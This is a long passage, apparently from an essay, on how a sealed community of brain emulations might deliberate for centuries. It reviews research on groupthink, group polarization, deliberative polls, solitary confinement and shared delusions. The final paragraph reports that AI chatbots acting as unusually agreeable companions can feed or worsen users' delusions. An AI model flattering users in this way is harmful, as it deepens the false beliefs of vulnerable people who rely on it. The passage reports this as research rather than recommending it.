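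Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested the theory more systematically. They had raters use a standard set of statements to describe how political groups behaved in historians' accounts of their decisions. The ratings broadly supported Janis's view of which groups had suffered from groupthink. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as a leader who pushed their own view, predicted groupthink, but the group's closeness and the stress it was under did not. The standard statements gave the researchers less freedom to interpret each case as they liked, although the historians still knew the outcomes.

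James Esser reviewed 25 years of research in 1998 and reached a similar conclusion from the laboratory experiments. They gave little support to the idea that closeness causes groupthink, but more to the idea that a domineering leader does harm. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups proposed more solutions and used more facts when the leader encouraged discussion than when the leader promoted one solution, whether or not the members knew one another well. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer options, and that members of close groups held back less information than members of other groups.

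Knowing each other can help people pool information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of three who tried to identify a suspect. Strangers did best when every member had all the evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when each member had clues the others lacked. This may be because people find it easier to tell a friend something that doesn't fit the general view.

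These experiments are also limited because the groups met briefly and their members had little to lose. A few months' acquaintance is a poor guide to what two centuries of friendship would do, or to how it would feel to disappoint the only companions one will ever have. The experiments are evidence against Janis's claim that closeness generally causes bad decisions, but they can't rule out that it does so in extreme conditions.

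Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records and recollections that Janis hadn't had. He concluded that Janis had exaggerated the influence of group dynamics and underestimated that of politics. Kennedy had inherited the invasion plan from the previous administration and worried he would look weak at home if he cancelled it. If Kramer is right, the advisers' silence may have mattered less than the president's own calculations, and a more outspoken group might have reached the same decision. Kramer's account is also an interpretation of selected cases, so it weakens Janis's best example but doesn't show that groupthink never happens.

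A designer can use the findings about leaders more easily than the findings about friendship. A community could keep its founders or most admired members from announcing a preference before others have spoken. It would be much harder, and perhaps cruel, to stop people from growing fond of one another over several centuries.

### What unlimited time would change

Emulation would remove deadlines more clearly than any other cause of early agreement. Jurors want to go home, and a president has to decide before the opportunity passes, but emulations with unlimited time could examine every option. They could also keep a complete record of what each member knew and go through it line by line, making it more likely that a fact known to only one member would be discussed. An operator could restore tired members to a rested state.

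The members would still have to want to continue. In one experiment on shared and unshared information, longer discussions were no more likely to end in an accurate decision. This may be because groups often spend extra time on what they already know. A community that deliberated for a century could do the same.

Loyalty would probably persist, and might grow stronger. A member who opposed the others would have to live with them for the next five hundred years, and couldn't move to another city or find new colleagues. Copies of one person might also feel that criticizing another copy meant criticizing themselves. Some people find self-criticism easy, so the choice of whom to copy could matter a great deal.

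Shared assumptions would be even harder to remove. If all the members assume that only conscious beings matter, more time gives them more opportunities to question this, but no particular reason to. Their initial preferences could also persist, because they would subject each new argument to a test they never applied to the old ones.

A long deliberation would even create new hidden profiles. If 1,000 copies divided a library between them and read for a century, almost everything each one learned would be unknown to the others. If passing it on took as long as learning it, each copy would need another 999 centuries to hear from all the others. They would presumably exchange summaries instead, and each would leave out whatever seemed unimportant given the views it already held.

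Kennedy's advisers learned within three days that their Bay of Pigs plan had failed, and the president changed how he consulted them before the missile crisis the following year. A sealed community that stopped too early on a moral question would have no such failure to learn from. Its members could keep agreeing for a thousand years, with little reason to reopen the question unless someone had required it from the start.

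## Whether talking makes opinions more extreme

When members of a group discuss an issue, their average opinion may shift further in the direction it already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. A community of emulations would hold a great many discussions, so even a small shift in the same direction each time could move its members far from their original values.

In ordinary speech, "polarization" means two camps moving apart. Group polarization happens within a single group, whose average opinion becomes more extreme. If two groups lean in opposite directions and both polarize, they move further apart.

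### An average can move without anyone becoming more extreme

Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, give the example of four people who state their positions on a scale from −5 to +5:

| Member | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 |
| B | +2 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +1 |
| D | −2 | 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | +2.0 |

The average has moved away from zero, so the group has polarized. But A, B and C haven't moved, and D has become neutral. The members' average distance from zero has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0, so they are less extreme as individuals.

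Lamm and colleagues reviewed ten published studies and suggested that much of the polarization in them came from minorities giving way like this. This couldn't explain all of it, because groups also polarized when nearly all their members started on the same side. An operator watching an emulated community would therefore need to look at each member's opinion, because the average can shift in the same way whether members are becoming more extreme or the last dissenter has joined the majority.

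### From risky choices to general opinions

The research began with a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner at MIT. Stoner asked male graduate students of industrial management to advise imaginary people facing 12 risky choices. One person, for example, could leave a secure job for life to join a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the lowest chance of the company being financially sound that they would accept before recommending the move, so a lower number meant more willingness to take risks. They answered alone, reached a unanimous answer in a group, and then answered alone again, knowing they were free to differ from the group.

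*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that 12 of Stoner's 13 groups tended to accept more risk than their members had before discussion, although most people had expected groups to compromise and avoid risks. Private opinions also shifted, but less consistently, with 39 percent becoming riskier, 16 percent more cautious and 45 percent staying the same.

Other researchers soon found questions on which discussion made people more cautious, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Discussion seemed to strengthen whichever inclination people already had. The shift was largest when they started with a strong inclination, and small when they started near the middle.

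In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions that had nothing to do with risk. They studied about 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, and asked them about the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and about Americans. A year later, David Myers and George Bishop put people into groups according to how racially prejudiced they were and had them discuss race relations. Lamm and colleagues give the averages:

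| Subject | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| Race relations, prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 |
| Race relations, unprejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |

In the race relations experiment, the gap between the two kinds of group grew from 4.0 points to 6.4, mostly because the prejudiced groups became more prejudiced. The students' opinions of de Gaulle moved less, from mildly favourable before they talked to only a little more favourable afterwards.

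People who answered the same question twice without a discussion didn't change their answers, so the shifts weren't just a result of answering twice. In several of the experiments, people kept their more extreme positions when they answered individually after the group had agreed.

Even a small shift could become serious if it were repeated. If every discussion had raised the students' opinion of de Gaulle by the same proportion, the average would have reached the top of the scale by the fifth discussion. But these experiments measured only one round of discussion, and whether the shifts would continue depends on what causes them.

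### Two explanations

One explanation is that people hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose four emulations are discussing whether the AI should stop wild animals from eating one another. Each knows two arguments in favour that the others don't, and all four know the same single argument against. Once they have shared everything, each knows eight arguments in favour and still only one against, so they will probably all feel more certain.

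Even perfectly open-minded members can be misled, because they have only a sample of the arguments that exist. People who lean one way have usually collected more arguments for that side. Sunstein calls this a limited "argument pool". If it were the only cause, polarization would slow down as members ran out of new arguments, and in a long-lived community most of it might happen early. But members could keep inventing arguments, and would probably invent more for the side they preferred.

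The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as having slightly more than the average of whatever the group admires. Someone who considers herself fairly bold may learn that everyone else is just as bold, and take a bolder position to stay above average. If several people do this, the average rises, and they may all have to become bolder again. This could continue long after the group has run out of new arguments.

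In some experiments, people learned one another's positions but heard no arguments, and their opinions still shifted about half as much as those of people who had a discussion. This is some evidence for social comparison, but it doesn't prove that they cared about their image, because someone else's opinion is also evidence about the right answer.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that tested the explanations against each other. The researchers created groups containing two subgroups with opposing views. Social comparison predicts that the subgroups will move apart, as members try to be good representatives of their own side, while the argument explanation predicts that they will move together, because each side hears points it had lacked. The subgroups moved together, and this shift was much larger than the groups' polarization.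 They converged less on popular topics, perhaps because people had already heard most of the arguments.

Researchers then disagreed about whether social comparison played any part. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* concludes that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. It was a reply to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought comparison motivated people to shift their opinions and arguments made shifting easier. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two processes often work together, although arguments tend to have the larger effect. For a designer, this suggests that what members have read and whom they argue with will matter more than how much they want to impress one another. But most participants, like those in the groupthink experiments, had no long future together,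 so their standing in the group mattered less to them than it would to emulations.

### When people should become more certain

A group that becomes more extreme hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Suppose three people are considering a claim that each would think equally likely to be true or false without any evidence. Each has found a separate piece of evidence that makes them 70 percent confident, which is the same as odds of 7 to 3. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

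(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7 to 1

or about 93 percent. All three should leave the discussion more confident than they came.

Three copies who had read the same book would have only one piece of evidence between them. They should still be 70 percent confident after talking. If they reached 93 percent, they would have counted the book three times. Copies could easily make this mistake, because hearing someone else reach the same conclusion feels like confirmation.

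Extreme conclusions can also be right. In a society that accepted slavery, abolition was an extreme position. Sunstein points out that the antislavery movement spread partly because people followed one another's lead, but he says the same of the rise of Nazism. To tell whether a shift was an improvement, an operator would have to examine the arguments that produced it, not just how far opinion had moved.

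### Like-minded neighbours in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied political discussion among people who already largely agreed. They recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People from each city met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples.

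Members of the Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and members of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so opinion in the two cities moved further apart. People within each group also came to agree more. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) note in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that this was true even of anonymous opinions, so people weren't simply saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

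The experiment was small, and it didn't put liberals and conservatives in the same group, so it can't show what a mixed group would have done. It is still a warning to a designer who picks members for their good judgment, since those members may be as like-minded as a group from Boulder.

### The deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, a form of discussion that avoids most of the conditions in Colorado. Organizers survey a random sample of people before and after they have a chance to learn about an issue and discuss it.

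The organizers draw the sample and pay people to attend, so that they don't get only those who already enjoy politics. The participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire about the policies and receive briefing materials in advance, which should be accurate and present the competing arguments fairly. At the event, the organizers randomly assign them to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes little. Between group sessions, everyone gathers to question a panel of experts with different views. At the end, the participants answer the questionnaire again, still anonymously.

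The organizers don't ask the groups to agree on anything, and they firmly discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussions. In most of the experiments that Lamm and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, the group had to reach a unanimous answer.

Several of these steps address the causes of polarization. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that group members may not have thought of. Random assignment makes it less likely that everyone in a group leans the same way. Keeping answers private and avoiding votes gives people less reason to compare themselves with others. Sunstein acknowledged in 1999 that Fishkin's groups didn't polarize, at least not systematically, and credited the setting, especially the material participants received on each issue.

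### What 21 polls found

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested this on a larger scale by combining 21 deliberative polls, 11 American and the rest from Britain, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. In these polls, 5,736 people had met in 372 small groups. The researchers counted each group's opinion on each issue separately, which gave them 2,601 cases.

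They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured how far a group's average moved towards the end it had started nearer to:

polarization = average after − average before, for a group that began above 0.5

polarization = average before − average after, for a group that began below 0.5

A positive result means the group became more extreme, and a negative one means it became more moderate. The average was −0.022, so a typical group that began at 0.60 would have ended at about 0.58. Groups became more extreme in 45 percent of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance.

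The researchers also found that members' opinions became more alike in about 60 percent of cases, but usually by very little. Groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members (men, the richer and the better educated) slightly less than half the time.

On average, a participant's opinion on an issue moved by 0.20, or a fifth of the scale. But groups didn't reliably move in any of the directions that critics of deliberation had feared.

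Luskin and colleagues think this is because the participants were weighing arguments. If they had mainly wanted approval, they would have become more alike and more extreme in group after group. People who weigh arguments could move in either direction, depending on what they hadn't considered before. The researchers suppose that each person has a "full-consideration" opinion, which they would hold if they had unlimited information and thought, and that good deliberation brings people closer to it. Christiano's proposal is an attempt to reach something like this opinion about everything at once.

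No one can observe a full-consideration opinion, however, so the argument is indirect. Careful thought would produce changes with no consistent direction, but so could careless changes of mind. The groups also had about 15 randomly chosen members each, so few groups would have leaned as strongly as one from Boulder, and groups near the middle polarize less. The mixture of people may therefore explain the difference from Colorado just as well as the briefing does.

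Fishkin co-wrote the analysis of his own method, which makes work by others more valuable. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analysed a large experiment in which Americans discussed government spending and taxes in randomly assigned small groups. They looked at how people's views changed depending on who else was in their group, and found that the changes didn't follow the pattern of group polarization. People across the political range seemed to be persuading one another.

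### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019. According to Fishkin and Diamond, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major issues in moderated small groups and in sessions with experts and presidential candidates from both parties. The researchers put the same questions to a control group of 844 voters who stayed at home.

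Before the event, participants rated 49 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of them. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and 19 of those shifts were statistically significant. Opinions in the control group hardly changed. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found that supporters of the two parties disliked each other much less afterward.

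This result and the analysis of 21 polls measure different things. In Dallas, the researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, who had been talking to one another in the same small groups. In a group with equal numbers of each, the gap between the two parties could have shrunk without changing the group's average. Like the undergraduate experiments in which opposing subgroups converged, the Dallas result supports the conclusion that people with opposing views tend to move closer together when they exchange arguments.

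### Doubts about the polls

Luskin and colleagues concede that men, the young, the less educated, and people with little interest in the subject are less likely to take part in the polls. But they argue that payment and persistent recruiting make the participants much more representative than those in most public discussions. Uneven turnout matters less for emulations, who are already in the simulation and don't have to be persuaded to attend. But a designer can sample only from people whose brains someone has modelled, and the first volunteers for brain emulation will probably be an unusual group.

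The changes may not last. PolicyEd's teaching page on America in One Room includes a question for students about why the participants "ultimately went back to their old views". But when Fishkin's team surveyed the participants and the control group again about a year after the event, the two groups still differed in how they planned to vote, and then in how they actually voted. The weekend seems to have had some lasting effect, even if many opinions on particular policies drifted back.

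It is hard to know what this means for an emulated community. Participants in Dallas went home to the friends and news programmes that had shaped their views, which members of a sealed community could not do. Changes that fade within a year in ordinary life might therefore become permanent for them, whether good or bad.

It is also unclear which part of the method changes people's opinions. People who know they will soon discuss an issue may read about it and change their minds before the event begins. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tried to isolate the effects of the discussion itself. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants discussed airport expansion before they discussed how towns should share tax revenue, and the other half did the reverse. By questioning people between the two sessions, the researchers could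 compare those who had discussed an issue with those who had only prepared for it. But this design can't separate the effects of the moderators, the experts and the mix of participants, because everyone was exposed to all three. Luskin and colleagues accept that there is little systematic evidence about the individual features.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the arguments people heard, and suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned ones. The link depends, however, on how one defines a good argument. If the result holds up, the quality of what people say may matter at least as much as the format. It also suggests that an average can hide differences between members, since some may be moving for good reasons while others move the opposite way.

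### Thinking alone

A lone deliberator can become more extreme too. In one of a series of experiments that the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues ran in the 1970s, participants heard from a partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner, while others did an unrelated task. Those who thought about the likeable partner liked him more than the people given the other task did, and those who thought about the unpleasant one disliked him more.

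Tesser's explanation is that thinking alone, like talking in a group, gives people a lopsided set of arguments. When people think about something, their existing beliefs bring to mind further thoughts that fit, and help them explain away whatever doesn't. The effect should then be stronger for people with well-developed beliefs about a subject. In an experiment he ran with Christopher Leone, men's opinions shifted more when they thought about football and women's when they thought about fashion, presumably because each group knew more about that subject. This is worrying for long reflection, since someone who has studied ethics for centuries will have very well-developed beliefs about it.

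These experiments are limited because the participants thought for only minutes, often about things they had no strong reason to get right. Shelly Chaiken and Suzanne Yates also reported in 1985 that thinking made opinions more extreme mainly in people whose feelings about an issue already matched their beliefs about it. Someone torn between two values may instead notice the conflict more after further thought. A designer who wanted a lone deliberator to avoid becoming more extreme might therefore look for a person with mixed feelings about the major moral questions.

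Repeating an opinion can also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their own view more often became more extreme. Part of a group's apparent influence may therefore come from members repeating themselves. A lone deliberator who restated their conclusions in a journal every year could become more extreme in the same way.

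But Brauer and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and adopted them. So companions who agree can add to the effect of repetition. Copies of one person might be especially prone to this because they find the same phrases natural.

None of these studies compares a year of solitary thought with a year of discussion. The evidence so far suggests that a like-minded group is probably more likely to become extreme than one of its members thinking alone, because people in the group also hear new one-sided arguments and compare themselves with each other. A mixed group under the conditions of a deliberative poll probably does better than either.

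### Copying the safeguards

Some features of a deliberative poll would be easier to provide in a simulation than in person. An operator could randomly assign members to new small groups every month, so that no group had time to form a party line, and could privately record everyone's opinions before and after each discussion. These records would show whether opinions were drifting in one direction and whether the discussions were causing it.

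Participants in a weekend poll can hide their views on a policy from a dozen strangers, but after two centuries of conversation, members of a community would know each other's views even if they never voted. Even if they gave their final answers in secret, social comparison might already have shaped what they sincerely believed. This may have happened in Colorado, where even the anonymous opinions became more extreme.

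If the moderator is another emulation, they will have opinions about the subject and may come to care about the result after a few decades of hearing people argue. A designer could use an AI system instead, but that would give an AI the kind of influence that Christiano's sealed simulated world is meant to prevent.

The community may also be unable to avoid a collective decision. A deliberative poll can end with a range of opinions, which politicians can use or ignore, but an AI needs an instruction. If the community has to agree on one, its members will feel some of the pressure that Fishkin's method removes. If an outside rule combines the members' private answers, they can deliberate more freely, but the designer must choose the rule and faces the difficulties that List and Pettit described.

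### Who would write the briefing

The briefing materials may be the hardest feature to copy. If people's opinions move towards the side with more and better arguments, whoever chooses the arguments strongly influences where they end up. The organizers of a poll on taxes can ask both parties to check the text for bias, but it isn't obvious who the parties are on a question such as whether the AI should create trillions of new people. A designer could include utilitarians and their critics and still leave out religious traditions that regard the question as impious, along with positions nobody has thought of yet.

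Sunstein sees the same difficulty in choosing a group's members, because deciding which range of views is appropriate requires some judgment about the question itself. Nobody would insist, for example, that a group discussing slavery today include someone who favoured it.

The briefing also influences what counts as moderate. A careful writer in Europe in 1300 might have prepared a balanced briefing on whether the authorities should burn heretics or only imprison them. A group that read it and chose a short prison sentence would have looked moderate, while the view that people should be free to believe what they liked would have fallen outside the range the briefing considered. A briefing written today could have similar gaps, and its authors would be as unlikely to notice them.

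One partial remedy is to give the community a complete library, including every book its designers disagree with, and let people who hold each view make the case for it, as Mill recommended. But the members couldn't discuss the whole library at once, so they would have to decide what to read first, and their existing opinions would influence that choice.

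## Whether companions keep a person sane

A deliberator who can no longer reason is no use to the AI, even if the briefing was fair. Companions could help prevent this in several ways. Someone who started to believe that the operator was hiding messages in the library catalogue might tell a friend, who could check and find nothing odd. Friends comfort one another and give the day structure, which an emulation may badly need if it has no meals, weather or job. Explaining ideas to others every week also gives a person a reason to keep using words in the ordinary way. Someone who spent three hundred years alone could develop a private vocabulary that made even a sound conclusion impossible for anyone else to understand.

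People at a distance can sometimes notice trouble too. In 1934 the American explorer Richard Byrd spent several months of the Antarctic winter alone in a hut, where fumes slowly poisoned him. He hid his illness from his main base, but his radio messages became so erratic that the men there guessed something was wrong and came to get him.

If the AI reasons about the deliberation without running it, the deliberator's companions would be the only people who could notice such signs.

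### Isolation in the laboratory and in prison

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed in a small, lit room. Translucent goggles blurred their vision, and gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled their sense of touch. They could leave whenever they liked, and most did within a few days. Many found it hard to think, and some saw things that weren't there, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks. They also changed their minds more than other students did after hearing recorded talks in favour of ghosts and telepathy.

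Coercion can't explain these effects, because nobody made the students stay. But they had lost sights and sounds as well as company. A lone emulation with a library and a garden would be much better off, so the McGill results are better evidence about how to furnish the simulation than about whether to put one person in it or several.

Most of the evidence on longer isolation comes from prisons. *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 1983) describes 14 men who had spent a median of two months in solitary cells at Walpole, a maximum-security prison in Massachusetts. Eleven had become painfully sensitive to ordinary smells and sounds, such as water running through the pipes. Ten had severe anxiety, and seven had distorted perceptions or hallucinations.

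The prisoners often couldn't tell what was real. One man tried to check what he heard with the prisoner in the next cell, but his neighbor sometimes heard things he didn't. "I know one of us is crazy, but which one?" he said. A person with one companion can discover that they disagree, but may need a third person to find out who is mistaken.

The men were suing the prison and so had a reason to exaggerate, although Grassian thought they tended to play down their symptoms. They said the symptoms eased within hours whenever they had a break from isolation. The lawsuit concerned conditions after August 1979, when officers closed the solid steel doors on the cells and took away radios, televisions and every book except the Bible. The men lost conversation with their neighbours on the same day as nearly all their other pastimes, so we can't tell from their symptoms which loss did more harm.

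The psychologist Craig Haney reviewed the wider literature in *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003). He reported that every published study of people who were isolated for more than ten days and who could not end their isolation had found psychological harm.

Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, found 13 studies that compared isolated prisoners with others in the same kind of prison. They could combine the symptom scores from five of these studies, covering 4,517 people. The isolated prisoners' psychological symptoms were worse by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about 67 percent of the others. For psychotic symptoms, such as disordered thinking, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations. Both differences are moderate,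 and full psychotic disorders seem to be rare even in solitary confinement. One large study also found that people who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as other former prisoners to die by suicide within a year of release.

Prisons are more likely to isolate people who are already mentally ill, which could produce such a difference even if isolation had no effect. But when Luigi and colleagues removed a study in which every prisoner was mentally ill, the overall difference rose to 0.51. Existing illness does seem to add to the risk. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, a review of isolation as a punishment, reports a higher risk of self-harm among isolated prisoners, and an even higher risk among those who already had a mental disorder.

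The effects of coercion are harder to separate from those of solitude. Isolated prisoners have almost no control over their lives, and hostile guards may distress them as much as solitude does. Luigi and colleagues left out studies of prisoners who had asked for isolation, so their results can't show how solitude affects people who want it.

### The Colorado study

One prison study found much less harm than its researchers expected. *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) followed men in Colorado who spent about 23 hours a day in single cells. The researchers compared these men with others in ordinary prisons and in a psychiatric prison, giving everyone written tests about every three months for a year. They predicted that the segregated men would get worse, and that those with a mental illness would do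 so fastest.

Every group in the study improved at first, mostly between the first and second tests, and then stayed about the same. The National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012) reports that 20 percent of the 247 men improved and 7 percent got worse. The segregated men had many symptoms, but they already had them at the start, as did many of the men in the comparison groups.

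Solitary Watch (2026), a group that investigates solitary confinement, calls the study widely debunked and quotes Haney's objection that the groups were not comparable. Men from the ordinary prisons had often spent time in punishment cells while waiting for a hearing, and some later went into segregation. The segregated men had been in isolation for an average of 30 days before their first test. If isolation does much of its harm in the first weeks, the tests may have begun too late to detect it. Human Rights Watch (2011) said that prisoners who didn't already have symptoms might have reacted differently.

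One of the researchers replied in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). Some critics had claimed the report didn't say how many prisoners it excluded for illiteracy or language barriers. She pointed out that it gave the figure, 2 percent, and discussed the exclusion as a limitation. She conceded that the groups had become mixed, but said no better comparison was possible without assigning men to segregation at random. She also warned against applying the results to harsher prisons, because men in Colorado could earn a television and more family visits by behaving well.

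That difference in conditions may matter to a designer. Prisoners at Walpole were deprived of nearly everything and deteriorated badly, while those in Colorado kept some comforts and some contact, and most of the men the researchers followed held steady. The studies used such different methods that the comparison is only suggestive, but a lone deliberator with plenty to do and occasional letters from outside might cope much better than the Walpole prisoners did. However, the letters would end the isolation of Christiano's simulated world, and they would be a form of company.

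### People who chose to be alone

Solo sailors and hermits provide better evidence of how solitude affects people when it isn't forced on them. Robin Knox-Johnston spent 312 days alone at sea in 1968 and 1969, winning the first non-stop solo race around the world. A psychiatrist who examined him before and after found him "distressingly normal" both times.

Donald Crowhurst, who entered the same race, stayed in the Atlantic and radioed false positions for months. He then filled his logbook with about 25,000 words, many of them on how a mind could free itself from the physical world by thought. He disappeared in July 1969, and a passing ship found his boat empty. Crowhurst faced disgrace and financial ruin if he went home, so solitude was only part of his trouble. But anyone reading the logbook as he wrote it would have known he needed help.

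Christopher Knight was alone for longer. He lived in the woods of Maine for 27 years, stealing food and books from nearby cabins until the police caught him in 2013. He could still hold a lucid conversation. He told the journalist Michael Finkel that without an audience he had lost his sense of identity. This could be the freedom from status that Carlsmith hoped his ghost would have, or the beginning of value drift.

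These people chose solitude, and the ones who hated it presumably gave it up early. A designer could look for someone with the same temperament. But a person who can live happily without others for 27 years may also care about them less than most people do, which would make that person an odd choice to decide what everyone's future should contain.

### Small crews

Researchers have studied groups confined together more carefully than people who choose to be alone, because space agencies need to know whether a crew could bear a flight to Mars. Some of the evidence comes from people who spend the winter at Antarctic stations. Many of them sleep badly and become irritable or low, but their stays rarely last more than a year.

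In June 2010, six men entered a set of sealed modules in Moscow for a 520-day imitation of a flight to Mars and back. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave them weekly questionnaires and tracked their sleep with wrist monitors. All six stayed to the end, without a serious breakdown, but they reacted very differently. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the last score comes from a questionnaire they took before the mission:

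| Crew member | Average stress | Average unhappiness | Tendency to present himself favourably | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.5 | 81 | Split his sleep between night and day |
| B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 69 | Lived on a cycle of about 25 hours |
| C | 21.5 | 20.9 | 56 | No disturbance |
| D | 1.1 | 2.6 | 56 | No disturbance |
| E | 31.1 | 49.8 | 25 | Symptoms of depression in 93 percent of weeks |
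| F | 31.5 | 35.1 | 81 | Worsening insomnia and lapses of attention |

Living together didn't even keep the six men on the same sleep schedule. For a fifth of the mission, A and B were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept. When the researchers asked each man afterwards whom he had talked to most, nobody named A. Members of an emulated community might run at different speeds, so one of them could become far more isolated from the group than A was.

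E may have been the unhappiest man in the crew, or he may just have been the frankest, since he cared least about making a good impression. Companions can notice only what a person lets them see. A member of an emulated community who feared that the operator would pause or reset anyone who seemed disturbed would have a strong reason to hide any distress.

The Mars crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. They may have got on well, or they may have found it easier to blame people they didn't have to live with. In an earlier confinement study in Moscow, one participant left on the 63rd day, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration. Unlike the Mars crew, the groups in that study hadn't trained together beforehand. An emulated person who fell out with the others might not be able to leave.

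NASA has run two similar missions, each with four volunteers who spent 378 days in a 1,700-square-foot habitat in Houston. All four members of the second crew completed the mission and came out on 31 October 2026, according to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*. Messages between the crew and the ground took up to 22 minutes each way, and the crew could reach their families only by email. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports that they had no outside contact for two weeks.

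Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. This gives some support to the case for company, although NASA chose the crew for their ability to get through the mission. NASA was still preparing to process their health and performance data when the mission ended, so the psychological results may be more mixed.

None of these studies kept one person alone in the same habitat for the same length of time, so they can't measure how much the companions helped. The crews also had work to do, doctors and psychologists to support them, and a date when they would go home. Basner and colleagues found that more than half the variation in ratings came from differences between the men that appeared early and mostly lasted throughout. An emulated person's sanity may therefore depend as much on who was chosen for emulation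 as on whether they have company.

### Delusions that pass between companions

Companions can also make each other worse. In shared psychotic disorder, one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described the condition in 1877 and named it *folie à deux* ("madness of two"). The person who starts it most often has schizophrenia or a delusional disorder. *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement* (Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz, 2021) describes a woman and her husband who believed that their neighbours were watching them and meant them harm. The couple said that two of their children believed it too.

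The people in these cases tend to depend on each other and see few outsiders. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes the treatment of a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years and shared a belief that people were persecuting them. In such a household, the second person's agreement reassures the first, and neither meets anyone who would question the belief. But a family that believes its neighbours are plotting against it will also avoid them, so the delusion may cause some of the isolation.

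More companions don't always help. *Folie a famille* (Srivastava and Borkar, 2010) describes a man with schizophrenia whose wife and three children all came to share his delusions of persecution. A vote among the five of them would have unanimously upheld the delusions.

Doctors have long treated the disorder by separating the people involved. In the family of five, a temporary separation weakened the delusions of the wife and children. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, the sister who had picked up the delusion improved markedly after doctors moved the two to different units, while the sister who had it first improved only slowly. Both were also taking antipsychotic drugs, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement. The mother and daughter in Geneva received drugs and therapy in separate wards, and the mother recovered while the daughter recovered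 partly.

*Folie à deux* (Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) briefly reviews the literature and concludes that most patients need several treatments, including separation. Nobody knows how often separation would work by itself. Most knowledge of the disorder comes from case reports, and doctors are more likely to write up a striking recovery than a dull failure. They also rarely see households where one person had a delusion and the others talked them out of it.

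The clearest lesson of reports like these is that a companion protects someone from delusion only if the companion is somewhat independent. Members of a sealed community could lose that independence over time, and copies of one person would start with less of it because they share blind spots. Such reports can't show, though, that an emulated community would go mad together.

### Companions who always agree

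Since 2025, psychiatrists and computer scientists have studied AI chatbots as an unusually agreeable kind of companion. Some people develop delusions, or get worse, during long conversations with them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that it isn't a recognized diagnosis, and that most of the cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of 800 million users, but the figure doesn't show how many were ill before they started chatting.

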